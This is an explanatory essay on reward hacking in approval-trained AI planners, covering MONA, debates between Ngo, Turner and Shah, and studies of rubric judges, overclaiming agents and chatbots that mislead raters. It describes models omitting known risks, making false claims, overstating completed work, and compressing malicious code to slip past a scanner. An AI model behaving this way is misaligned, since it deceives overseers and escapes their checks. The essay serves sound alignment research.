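1. She forecasts how she would finish the move herself from this point and approves the step if it would help her. This is one of the safest options and the most restrictive, because a step that would help only someone more skilled than her earns nothing.
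2. She forecasts how useful the step will be if the planner carries on, without watching what it does next. The team expects this to be the right choice in many cases, since people find it easier to evaluate a plan than to produce one. Their main experiments used it.
3. She hands the forecast to a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. The step then has to make sense to the predictor, and she has to trust the predictor's motives. In the loan case, traders might spot the hidden signal and correctly bet on a high score without telling anyone why. The overseer would then reward the hack unknowingly.
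4. She finishes the move herself in a realistic simulator, or in the real system, and bases her approval on how well it went. The planner gains nothing from hacks that she would almost never complete. It does gain from nudging her into completing one without noticing, which is the failure in the loan test, with the frozen model in her place.
5. She lets the planner finish the move in a simulator and rates the step by the result. With a perfect simulator, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary training. A real simulator leaves things out, so the planner at least has no incentive to exploit whatever is missing.
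6. She lets the planner finish the move in the real system, observes the final reward and works out the approval exactly as ordinary reinforcement learning would. MONA then has no benefit.

Even with this list, a hospital should rehearse the move on a copy of its records before running the plan. It can use the result to decide whether to go ahead with tonight's move without using it to train the planner. If the result is used in training, the planner learns to write plans that do well in rehearsal, and a rehearsal in which nothing fails does not test the restore.

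Farquhar and colleagues left it to later work to measure how safety and performance change along this list in a realistic setting.

### Costs

An agent trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one trained the ordinary way, because ordinary training maximises total reward and MONA does not. Some of the lost reward would have come from hacks, and some from good strategies that no overseer could have recognised in advance. The team thinks a move like AlphaGo's would be difficult or impossible to reach with MONA, since the foresight behind it surprised people.

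MONA can still, in principle, outperform imitation of an expert. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert if the approval of each action equals the expected reward when the expert takes over afterwards. In each state, the agent then picks the best action on the assumption that the expert will finish the job, and the result follows from the policy improvement theorem. If the approval instead assumes that an ideal agent takes over, the MONA agent is itself optimal. Both proofs assume exact approval and perfect training, and both measure success by the same reward that an agent might hack.

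The team does not recommend MONA for current systems, because they think developers can still detect and patch those systems' failures. They suggest trying more monitoring first. They worry about later systems. In their example, an agent trained to make money by operating a computer happens upon the idea of emailing ransomware, and a basic scanner catches the malicious code. If the developers then use ordinary training to penalize the agent for triggering the scanner, a capable agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent has no reason to learn this, because compressing the code does not make the step look more useful to the overseer. The team compares training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which selects for the bacteria that survive it.

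They do see a case for using MONA sooner when even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all.

### Ngo's objection and the reply

In 2020, well before MONA, the researcher Richard Ngo argued that short-sighted training would be much harder and bring no clear gain in safety. Farquhar and colleagues cite him as questioning its value.

Ngo pointed to the burden that approval places on the overseer, who has to foresee how each action will turn out and may need to understand more than the agent does, whereas rewarding outcomes only requires recognising a good one. AlphaGo's developers could reward winning. Ngo thought the project would have taken years or decades longer if they had first needed to understand the merits of each move.

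He also doubted that the training would produce short-sighted thinking. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s. Now define a reward

R = M(s, a) − γ·max M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions available there. The value of an action under ordinary training is its reward plus γ times the value of the best next action. If the reward is R, the subtracted term cancels the future part, and the value comes out as exactly M(s, a). A long-sighted agent trained on R therefore has the same best actions as a short-sighted agent trained on M. If long-term planning helps the first agent choose well, it helps the second as well, because the second has to predict an approval that already takes the long term into account.

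Ngo's last argument was about manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and earns approval for each paragraph. To judge an early paragraph, the overseer has to predict where the book is going. If it will contain propaganda that would sway her, an accurate prediction exposes her to it, and she may reward the paragraph that leads there. If her predictions are too vague to sway her, Ngo argued, they will also be too vague for her to reward plans that depend on detail, such as building a rocket.

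Defenders of short-sighted training accepted that it need not produce short-sighted thinking. They argued that it still helps because a small error in a reward for outcomes can make some extreme behaviour optimal, while a small error in someone's approval of actions rarely does. They pointed to a well-known agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles because circling scored points, which a person approving each action would have rejected. They also expected the overseer, helped by AI assistants, to be more capable than the agent and so able to provide the foresight needed.

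The disagreement was mainly about whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Ngo thought that a competitive agent would need an overseer who estimates them, and that the overseer might as well look at the actual consequences instead. The defenders thought that people often judge actions by habits and rules they already trust.

Later evidence supports each side on a different point. Ngo acknowledged that M and R are equivalent only if the agent cannot influence the process that trains it, but he thought an agent was unlikely to stumble on tampering by accident. In Camera Dropbox and the loan task, ordinary training did find ways to defeat the camera and the monitor, although the team had put those hacks within easy reach and no agent touched the training code. However, one defender had suggested letting the agent finish the job and then approving each of its actions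 separately. Ngo objected that the overseer would then approve every step of a successful manipulation. The loan test with simulated outcomes supports him, and MONA's constraint on approval rules the suggestion out.

Ngo also conceded that his arguments are weaker for agents that only propose high-level ideas, such as scientific theories. Many planners fit this description fairly well. When a plan takes years to carry out, nobody can wait for the results, so any training signal has to include a forecast.

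### An approver that has to learn

The approver in the camera grid had the right behaviour built in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent extension of the project, tested approvers that had to learn it.

Heath first checked the original result against the data that the DeepMind team had released. The ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5 per cent of episodes and behaved as the designers intended in 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent with a perfect approver hacked the reward in 0.0 per cent and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. These figures come from the released files, not from a new full-length training run.

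He then built an approver from two simple statistical classifiers. One estimated the chance that a move belonged to intended behaviour, the other estimated the chance that it belonged to a hack, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. With the best of these approvers, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of episodes.

The comparison doesn't show that the imperfect approver caused the drop from 99.9 to 11.9 per cent, because the best run with a learned approver used only 1,536 training steps, while the original runs used about a million. Heath attributes the shortfall to too little training. He also warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking may mean little. He ran most settings only once, on a four-by-four grid. With longer training, the agent might learn the task or start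 hacking.

Training the classifier that detects hacks also requires labeled examples of hacking. Hacks are easy to label on a small grid where everyone can see the blocked camera. But MONA is most valuable in cases where nobody can supply those labels, so an approver there would have to learn what is useful without them.

### A whole plan is one step

If a planner writes a fifty-page proposal and then receives a rating, the whole proposal is one step, however many stages it describes. Within that step, the planner has the same incentives under MONA as under any other approval-based training.

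A trick that would take two steps when carrying out a job can therefore fit into one document. Suppose the hospital planner's opening section defines "recovery" as restarting the new database, which staff have tried many times, and a later section says that recovery has been thoroughly tested. Both statements are accurate, but together they hide the fact that the procedure for going back to the old system is untested. Because the overseer gives the whole document one rating, training reinforces the definition and the claim together.

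She could rate the plan section by section, before the planner writes the next one. MONA would then remove the incentive to plant a definition for later use, since the later section's rating would not count towards the earlier section's reward. Farquhar and colleagues recommend that a step be no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than a step in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. They admit that the second limit may be a severe constraint for very capable agents, and that they don't know how severe.

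Plans are hard to split this way because their most serious faults are often omissions. In the silent version of the hospital plan, no section is bad, but none mentions the missing test, and someone can notice this only by considering the plan as a whole. Smaller steps would make each rating more accurate, but nobody would be responsible for catching the omission.

Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent could explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer approves it. They write that this does not undermine the case for MONA but can make single-step reward hacking more likely. In Camera Dropbox, the developers could disallow explanations, because the approver can score a move without them. The hospital's head of IT, however, cannot easily ignore the planner's explanation, because it makes up most of the proposal.

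MONA still helps when a planner submits many proposals to the same overseer. Suppose the planner recommends, as part of a routine tidying of files, that staff move old test records into an archive. A month later it proposes the database move, and the head of IT approves it partly because she can't easily find the record showing that nobody tested the restore. If training links the two proposals, the approval of the second reinforces the first. MONA trains the tidying proposal only on its own rating. The same applies to successive drafts, provided each draft gets its own reward. The planner then has no incentive to put an obvious flaw in the first draft so that correcting it in the second reassures the overseer.

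Farquhar and colleagues defend the remaining exposure by arguing that single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones. For example, a reviewer can read a program's code and see that it prints the expected answers without solving the problem. A proposal that leaves out a known risk is harder to catch, because the head of IT would have to look through the test records, and nothing in the proposal gives her a reason to.

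## How approval comes to reward the way a plan is presented

The hospital's head of IT has to judge the database move from a document that the planner wrote. Presentation is whatever in such a document changes the overseer's rating without changing what the plan would do, such as its wording, its length, or the absence of one worrying sentence. The argument that approval training rewards presentation has four premises:

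1. The overseer rates the proposal, not the effects of carrying it out.
2. Some features of a proposal raise its rating without making the plan safer.
3. The planner can vary those features.
4. Training strengthens whatever raised the rating.

If all four conditions hold, training makes those features more common, whether or not the plans become safer. The argument still applies under MONA, which removes only hacks that need several steps.

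### The premises in the hospital case

The head of IT rates the plan before the move happens, so she can judge it only from its text and what she already knows about the hospital's systems. If she opened the test records herself, her rating would depend partly on a fact that the planner can't change by rewording the plan.

The silent and candid versions describe the same steps and have the same chance of failure. Their invented ratings, 8 and 5, differ only because the candid version includes one more accurate sentence. That sentence counts as presentation under the definition above, as does a clear layout that helps the overseer follow the steps, so presentation can make a rating more or less accurate. The argument depends only on some presentation raising the ratings of safe and unsafe plans alike, as a confident promise to restore the old system would.

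The planner can change these features in seconds by dropping a sentence or adding a page, whereas testing the restore procedure delays the move by a week.

With these ratings, the first training step makes the silent version more common and the candid one rarer. If the ratings stay the same, continued training leads the planner to write the silent version almost every time.

This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. The planner may have left out any discussion of untested procedures because most migration plans in the text it learned from leave it out too. The training step depends only on the text and its rating, so it reinforces an accidental omission as much as a deliberate one.

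### How much of a high rating is safety

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how large the effect can be. A plan's rating R is the sum of its true safety S and its presentation P, each measured relative to the average plan. S and P are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves), with a standard deviation of 1 for safety and 2 for presentation, so plans vary twice as much in presentation as in safety.

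The expected safety of a plan with rating R is R multiplied by safety's share of the total variance:

E[S | R] = R · 1²/(1² + 2²) = R/5.

On average, a plan rated 4 gets 0.8 points from safety and 3.2 points, or four fifths of its rating, from presentation. Only about one plan in 27 is rated 4 or higher, yet a plan rated exactly 4 has almost a one in five chance of being less safe than average.

The gains from training split in the same proportion. Developers often reward a high rating and penalise the planner for moving away from its original behaviour. Under that rule, the best policy gives each plan a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(R/λ), where R is the plan's rating and λ is the strength of the penalty. In this example, average safety rises by 1/λ and average presentation by 4/λ, so a 5-point rise in ratings includes 1 point of safety.

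Safety still rises here, so presentation wastes most of the training and makes the ratings misleading, but it doesn't make the plans worse. If presentation and safety have covariance c, average safety changes by (1 + c)/λ, so it falls only when c is below −1 (a correlation below −0.5). This could happen in practice, because a plan that deals with a hazard has to mention it, while a plan that ignores the hazard reads more smoothly.

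Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model judge's score in almost the same way, as true quality plus bias plus random noise. When an overseer picks one plan out of many, a lucky error can decide the winner as easily as good presentation can. But over thousands of training steps, random errors largely cancel out, while a bias pushes the same way every time. Wang, Hao and colleagues count training as reward hacking only if the bias term grows while true quality stays flat or falls, so the illustration with independent terms would not qualify.

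### Planners that aim at the score

In 2022, Alex Turner considered designs in which one part of a system proposes plans and a grader scores them. He argued that if the designers succeed in making the proposer care about the score, it will look for plans that the grader overrates, because those score highest.

He compared two children, one who wants to work hard and one who wants his mother to judge that he works hard. They behave alike while she is cleverer than they are. Later, the second child notices that her judgement also depends on things unrelated to work, and he does more of those things.

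Turner's argument relies on the optimizer's curse, which also limits best-of-N sampling. The more options an imperfect judge scores, the more the winner's score is likely to overstate its quality. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so a thorough search will find proposals that fool the grader. Turner was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand an equally smart proposer, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader was somewhat smarter. He was less worried about approval-directed agents that choose from a short list of actions. But he expected a smart agent to find seriously manipulative actions if each could be three paragraphs of English, and most written plans are longer than that.

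He also distinguished this from training with grades. Rewarding a system shapes how it thinks, but the system doesn't necessarily come to care about the reward. His argument therefore applies to an approval-trained planner only if training happens to make it aim at approval, while the four premises apply whether or not it does.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked what the alternative was and why it would avoid the same problem. The mother has to instil the value of hard work somehow, and she may instil something slightly different. Her child might come to value difficulty for its own sake and take harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. In nearly all the proposals Shah thought might help, information that people supply about what is good determines which plans the AI favours. If this process goes slightly wrong, strong selection produces bad plans.

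Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. An agent that wants diamonds may stumble on a plan that fools it, but it doesn't want to be fooled, whereas an agent that wants a high score looks for such plans. Shah doubted that the contrast was so sharp. An AI that wants diamonds and keeps looking for cheaper ways to make them will have to decide how many impurities a diamond can contain, and it will then in effect be searching for mistakes in its own idea of a diamond.

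Turner and Shah also disagreed about how much safety comes from considering only a few plans. Turner said he usually considers three at most, which makes the optimizer's curse much weaker. Shah answered that the small number doesn't provide safety by itself, because whatever generated those three plans presumably didn't do so at random.

Shah's answer seems right for a planner trained on ratings. Suppose that after a year of training, the hospital's planner writes just one proposal for each job. It doesn't visibly search through alternatives, but training has already compared thousands of earlier proposals and reinforced the habits that scored well. Turner's distinction still matters for what happens next, because a planner that doesn't aim at the score will mostly repeat the habits that exploited raters' blind spots during training, while one that does will look for new blind spots.

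One commenter compared the overseer to a charitable funder, who reads many proposals from people seeking money and responds by making the checks harder to fool. Turner replied that funders can't choose who applies, whereas AI developers choose what to build. The same commenter suggested that a careful evaluator could refuse to score a plan that she couldn't safely assess. Shah similarly argued that graders don't need to be perfect as long as the planner can't exploit their errors. Experiments would be needed to measure how easily planners find those errors.

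### Preferred plans and helpful plans

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether people can recognise a good plan by reading it. Language models wrote two plans for each of 300 multi-step maths and trivia questions. The 126 participants said which plan they thought would help them more, then answered the question using one of the two, chosen at random. Across 4,388 attempts, the team measured how helpful each plan was from participants' speed and accuracy, adjusted for their skill.

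The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one 52 per cent of the time in maths and 56 per cent in trivia. Guessing would give 50 per cent. GPT-4o picked the more helpful plan 59 per cent of the time in maths and 56 per cent in trivia. The six reward models tested, which developers use to score answers during training, ranged from 51 to 60 per cent. Individuals did about equally well with the plan they had picked and the one they had rejected, so their own preferences didn't predict which plan would help them more.

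Five surface features of plans, including the number of steps and how many words a plan shared with the question, predicted preferences much better than they predicted helpfulness. Together they explained 12 to 14 per cent of the variation in people's preferences and 37 to 58 per cent of the variation in the models' preferences, but at most about 5 per cent of the variation in helpfulness. People tended to prefer shorter plans, while the models favoured plans that repeated the question's words. In one maths problem, every participant chose a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct plan with a redundant last step.

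The plans in the study were short instructions for solving puzzles, and the study measured how helpful they were, not how safe they were. The team had also checked the plans by hand, so people were often choosing between two serviceable ones. A head of IT might be better at telling a safe plan from a reckless one, but she would still be rating plans before anyone had tried them. Some flaws in the study's plans appeared only when people followed them. One plan told people to find a fact with a single web search, and the search led one of them to an irrelevant page.

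### Ratings given before the results

Balepur and colleagues did not train a planner on the preferences they collected. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot on ratings of this kind. A larger language model played the customer, who talked to the chatbot, decided what to buy and then rated the conversation. The chatbot could see a full table of product features, but the customer could not. The team scored the purchase separately. Buying nothing scored 0, buying something that lacked a required feature scored −1, and a suitable purchase scored higher the cheaper it was.

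As training went on, satisfaction rose steadily while the true score fell below zero, which left customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, although neither did. More generally, it exaggerated good features and left out or played down bad ones. When the simulated customers saw a simulated result of their purchase before giving a rating, satisfaction and the true score rose together. The team's models for restaurant recommendations and online course advising showed the same pattern.

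The chatbot gives advice, not plans, and its training raters were simulated. Still, the arrangement resembles the hospital's, because the planner has test records that the overseer hasn't read. The experiment is also an unusually clean test of the first premise, since the true score no longer fell when the team changed whether raters saw a result.

Experiments with human raters had already found something similar. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training increased people's approval of a model's answers without necessarily making the answers more correct. After training, the wrong answers were more convincing, and evaluators accepted them more often. Models trained on a more accurate reward misled people far less.

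### What agents write about their own work

Training can strengthen a misleading feature only if the planner sometimes produces it. AI agents' reports on completed work suggest that current models already produce misleading features quite often. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 per cent of these runs ended with a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.

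*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) covers false or unsupported claims that coding agents make about their own actions and results. Overstated success was the most common kind, at 69.3 per cent. One agent reported that it had fixed a database's set-up, but its code discarded every command meant to create the tables.

Confident reports can also sway model overseers. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), web agents told to sound confident and play down problems succeeded about as often as agents told to report problems faithfully, but two model judges overestimated the confident agents' success rates by about 20 percentage points.

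These results support the premise that a planner can vary the misleading features of its plans. If a planner already omits known gaps from many of its proposals, training has many examples to reward. However, the results don't show that approval training caused the overclaiming, and a report on finished work is easier to check than a plan.

### Training on a judge with a known flaw

To test whether training picks up a judge's bias, Wang and colleagues added one on purpose. In rubric-based training, a model judge marks each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and the marks become the reward. The team trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on the usual marks plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had a chosen irrelevant feature. The feature was a specific word, a blessing, praise for the answer itself or a particular format. This let them track the usual marks and the bonus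 separately.

They tried each feature on two sets of tasks, one for following instructions and one for health questions. In six of the eight combinations, the total reward kept rising while the usual marks fell or levelled off. In the other two, the model never picked up the feature, and they suspect it was too rare in those answers for training to find. On a benchmark of health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after ordinary training and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

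The model was quickest to exploit features that were already more common in good answers. On the instruction tasks, the odds of using a favoured word were slightly higher in successful answers than in failed ones (an odds ratio of 1.09), and the model began exploiting the bonus for it at step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers (0.53), and the model didn't begin exploiting its bonus until step 478. The team's explanation is that ordinary training reinforces any feature that accompanies success, so the model uses it more and discovers the bonus sooner.

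If this also holds for plans, the head of IT is most likely to be misled by features that usually accompany good work. A long section on recovery is probably more common in careful plans than in careless ones, so ordinary training would encourage it well before the planner learned that length alone raises the rating. Features that are hard to produce should spread more slowly than easy ones, such as leaving out a sentence. Qwen3-4B could produce the required format only 66 per cent of the time when asked, against 95 per cent or more for the other features, and its use of the format grew more slowly once it had found the bonus.

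The large bonus and simple features probably made the flaw easier to exploit than most real ones. The experiment shows that training can find a judge's bias without anyone pointing it out, but it doesn't show how often real overseers have biases this strong.

### What a checklist rewards

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judges without planted flaws. They trained a model to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak judge or a strong one to apply the rubrics. A panel of three more capable models then checked the marks. For each version of the trained model, they counted how many of the criteria its judge newly marked as satisfied were rejected by the whole panel.

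With the weak judge, the rejected share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. With the strong judge it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and didn't grow.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. In about a third of the 53,447 rejected cases, a criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In another 18 per cent, the judge inferred a claim that the answer never made. Both errors could help the hospital's silent version. If a criterion asks for a tested way back to the old system, an overseer might accept a way back without noticing that the plan doesn't mention a test, or assume that staff must have tested it.

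Accurate marking did not solve the problem. On medical questions with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's for 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's for 78.4 per cent when it did not. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

The team traces this to the rubrics. About 90 per cent of the marks were for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9 per cent were for being correct or leaving something out. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share they met of the criteria for correctness and omission fell slightly. The link is a correlation, and the team trained each model only once.

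Any checklist for plans seems likely to have the same imbalance. Its writers can easily require a schedule, a budget and a section on recovery, but they can't list every way a plan might mislead. If a criterion requires a section on risks, a paragraph of standard warnings earns as much credit as the one warning that matters.

A decline in quality is stronger evidence of reward hacking than generous marking. A judge who adds two points to every answer changes nothing in training, because training responds to differences between ratings. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), an independent measure of quality rose and then fell while the rubric score kept improving and the model met more and more criteria only in the judge's opinion. Generous marking alone can't explain that decline in quality. *Rubric Dropout* addresses the problem by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so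 that the model can't rely on a fixed template.

### Planners trained on a grader's approval

All these training experiments used answers or advice, but Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a planner on approval alone. They took research goals from published papers and had another model write ten criteria for each goal. Qwen3-30B, an open language model, wrote the plans. A frozen copy of the same model graded them without anyone carrying them out, and the reward was the share of criteria that a plan met.

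Plans grew much longer in early experiments. The team had expected this, since a longer plan is more likely to touch on each criterion and model judges tend to favour length. They limited plans to 750 words and penalised any that ran over, but did not limit the length of the model's reasoning before the plan.

The limit removed only one way to get higher scores from the grader. Those scores kept rising throughout training, but after about 120 steps they no longer matched the ratings of a stronger model that was not used in training. The gap was clearest on cost and effort, where the stronger model rated the plans as getting worse while the training grader rated them as improving. Later plans also contained more superfluous detail, which the team thinks may have misled the grader. They therefore used the planner from step 100 for their main results.

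Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared this planner's work with the original model's on 100 goals, with three experts to a goal. They preferred the trained planner's plans 70 per cent of the time, and thought these plans met the requirements better and were a sounder way to investigate the question. However, the experts found these plans more feasible only 36 per cent of the time and clearer to carry out only 44 per cent of the time.

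The improvement is probably real, since human judges who played no part in the training also saw it. But it depended on the word limit and on a stronger grader, which the team used to decide when to stop training, and developers training the most capable models would have no stronger grader. Like the grader, the experts judged only the written plans. In 73 per cent of comparisons they expected the trained plan to lead to better research, but nobody carried out the research to check. Balepur and colleagues found that people making similar predictions were right little more than half the time, although those people were not experts and the tasks were puzzles.

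In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe another way to please a grader of research plans. Existing methods often draw the research question and the grading criteria from the same content, so a planner can earn reward by paraphrasing the question. They measured this leakage at 12 to 34 per cent in existing datasets, and reduced it to 3.7 per cent by taking the question from a paper's goal and background and the criteria from its methods and experiments. A hospital planner could similarly repeat the head of IT's request for "a reliable recovery procedure" in its proposal. She would recognise her own requirement and might credit the plan with meeting it.

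Goel and colleagues' grader had the criteria and a model solution, neither of which the planner could see, and its scores still drifted away from the stronger model's. At the hospital, the head of IT lacks that advantage and does not have the test records, which the planner does have. Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot also had information that its customers lacked, and it learned to make false claims.

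## What a stricter approval standard can mean

A head of IT who learns that her planner writes reassuring proposals will probably become stricter with it. Strictness can mean at least four things:

- A higher approval bar: a plan needs a better rating before she approves it.
- A larger penalty: a plan loses more when she finds a fault in it.
- More scrutiny: she is more likely to find a hazard that the plan doesn't mention.
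- More suspicion: she marks a plan down for what it leaves out, even if she has found nothing wrong.

### Strictness at the hospital

In the invented ratings for the database move, the silent version scored 8, the cautious version (which postpones the move to test the restore) scored 7, and the candid version scored 5. With a bar of 6, the head of IT approves the silent and cautious versions. If she raises the bar to 7.5, she rejects the cautious version, the safest of the three, and still approves the silent one. Raising the bar does not correct her ratings, so a plan she overrates keeps its advantage.

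A penalty applies only if she finds the fault. Suppose she discovers the untested restore with probability s and then takes L points off the silent version. Its average rating becomes 8 − sL, so the cautious version does better only if sL is greater than 1. If she finds the problem one time in twenty, L must exceed 20, which is more than twice the plan's rating. If she finds it half the time, a penalty of just over 2 is enough. In this formula, a larger penalty can make up for less scrutiny, and vice versa. She can raise the penalty just by deciding to, but to scrutinize plans more closely she has to open the test records.

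The bar also affects how much good her scrutiny does. Suppose she gives only a yes or no, and rejects any plan in which she finds an unmentioned hazard. With a bar of 6, the cautious version always passes and the silent one passes only if she misses the hazard, which has probability 1 − s, so even a little scrutiny favours the cautious version. With a bar of 7.5, the cautious version never passes, so the planner does better with the silent version unless she catches the hazard every time.

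The overseer can be suspicious without opening the records. She might take 2 points off any plan that promises to restore the old system without giving the date of the last test. The silent version then drops to 6 and the cautious version stays at 7. However, the planner can respond with a sentence such as "staff verify recovery procedures regularly", which sounds like an answer but gives no date. She may also mark down plans for omitting something irrelevant, which encourages the planner to discuss every hazard she might think of.

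An overseer can be strict in one of these ways and lax in another. One head of IT might approve one plan in ten without opening the test records, while another reads all the records and approves every plan in which she finds no fault. AI judges show a similar split. *OSReward* (2026) tests judges that decide whether an agent has completed a task on a computer, and scores them separately on recognising successes and failures. Most judges accepted almost everything, including failures. A smaller group caught more failures but rejected more good work. Even so, every judge's most common mistake was to accept an incomplete task as a success, and this mistake made up two thirds of all errors.

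### Ten units of effort

This example uses invented numbers to show how a higher bar can make plans less safe. A planner has 10 units of effort to divide between real safety and presentation. Effort here could be computing time, space under a word limit, or the delay that the hospital will tolerate. Each unit spent on safety adds 1 to the rating and each unit spent on presentation adds 2. A plan with x units in safety therefore has the rating

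x + 2(10 − x) = 20 − x.

With the bar at 8, a plan that puts all its effort into safety passes with a rating of 10. With the bar at 16, a plan can pass only if it puts 4 units or fewer into safety. Between 10 and 20, each extra point on the bar lowers the most safety a passing plan can have by one unit. Above 20, the overseer rejects every plan, so the planner learns nothing from the verdicts.

What the planner learns also depends on how the overseer turns ratings into rewards. If the reward is the rating itself, the planner does best by putting all 10 units into presentation, wherever the bar is. If the reward depends only on whether the plan passes, all passing plans earn the same. Suppose the planner is equally likely at first to put any whole number of units from 0 to 10 into safety. At a bar of 8, every plan passes, so the average put into safety stays at 5 units. At a bar of 16, only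 plans with 0 to 4 units of safety pass, and if training removes the rest, the average falls to 2.

The result reverses if presentation adds less than safety does, or if it takes no effort. The table gives the units of safety in a passing plan under each of three assumptions. In the last column, the planner can add up to 6 points of presentation without effort.

| Approval bar | Presentation adds 2 per unit | Presentation adds 0.5 per unit | Presentation is free, up to 6 points |
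|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | any amount | at least 6 | at least 2 |
| 10 | any amount | all 10 | at least 4 |
| 12 | at most 8 | no plan passes | at least 6 |
| 16 | at most 4 | no plan passes | all 10 |

In the last two columns, a stricter standard forces the planner to put more into safety, until the standard is too strict for any plan to pass. But if presentation uses no resources and has no upper limit, a plan with no safety at all can meet any standard.

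A planner can change its wording and give up almost nothing, so the case where rewording has no downside probably describes many planners better than the first column does. This changes under a word limit, such as the 750 words that Goel and colleagues set, because each reassuring sentence takes the place of one that might have described a real precaution.

Scrutiny changes how much approval each unit of effort earns. If the head of IT checks the recovery section against the test records, polishing that section might add 0.5 per unit instead of 2. With the bar still at 8, a passing plan then needs at least 6 units of safety, up from none.

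### Rewarding the part that can be measured

Economists have studied a closely related problem. In the classic treatment, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) ask how to pay someone whose job has several parts when the employer can measure only some of them. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

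In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, and pay rises with measured performance at a rate α. If the worker is indifferent to risk and only the first task is measurable, the best rate is

α = B₁ − kB₂.

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured task, and k is how much effort the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each extra unit on the measured one. If the tasks compete for attention, k is positive and the employer should pay less for measured results than they are worth to her. If working on one task makes the other easier, k is negative and she should pay more than they are worth to her.

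Both cases could arise at the hospital. A long recovery section may take the place of a restore test. But a planner that proposes the test and receives the results can write the section easily, because it has a date and an outcome to report. If planners usually produce good recovery sections this way, rewarding those sections encourages testing.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe an extreme case in which a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's care and attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that care, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus would lead the contractor to put all their effort into finishing on time. This result assumes that people willingly do some work without a bonus and will divide that effort as the employer asks.

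For a planner, the closest equivalent to a salary is to use ratings to choose among its plans but not to train it. This keeps any good habits the planner already has, but doesn't help if it has none. The comparison is limited because a planner isn't paid and doesn't get tired. Presentation is also less useful than basic skills, which are worth teaching even if a test overrates them. Improving a plan's presentation is closer to what a South Carolina teacher did in 1989, when she gave her students answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

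An employer can also restrict the activities that compete with the work she wants, instead of cutting the reward for measured work. The head of IT could replace the free-form recovery section with a short form for the date, result and supervisor of the last test. The planner could still fill it in falsely but would have far less room for persuasive prose. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with stronger incentives, and another worker the rest. A hospital could train one planner on its schedules, which are easy to check, and leave recovery to another planner that it doesn't train on ratings.

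### What happens when the grader gets stricter

Training experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary several kinds of strictness, mostly with answers to questions instead of plans. The simplest comparison is between graders that wrongly reject good work and graders that wrongly accept bad work. If these errors are random, they have the same effect. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) measures the strength of the training signal as 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, so a grader that wrongly accepts 5 per cent of bad answers and wrongly rejects 35 per cent of good ones gives as strong a signal as one with those rates reversed. The effects can differ when errors follow a pattern, because a model can learn to trigger or avoid it.

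Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied patterned errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training small language models on decimal arithmetic with faults built into the checker. When the checker rejected correct answers written in a common format, the models took longer to train but reached about the same accuracy. When it accepted wrong answers, training stalled or collapsed. For example, when the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", the models learned to write code and make up its output, and their true accuracy fell almost to zero.

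In the most severe test, the checker rejected every correct answer in English. Both models eventually learned the arithmetic, but one did so by answering in Chinese and the other by adding repetitive English words that confused the language detector. An unreasonable standard can teach a model ways around it as well as the task itself. Egashira and colleagues also point out that a model has nothing to learn from in an area where the checker rejects everything, as with the bar above 20 in the effort example.

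A stricter standard did worse in one of their comparisons. One checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the truth, whether too high or too low. The team then halved this tolerance, accepting near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. The narrower tolerance let through fewer errors at first, but training ended worse, probably because the checker now pushed the model consistently in one direction. An overseer who punishes plans for exaggerating risks but not for understating them would create a similar push.

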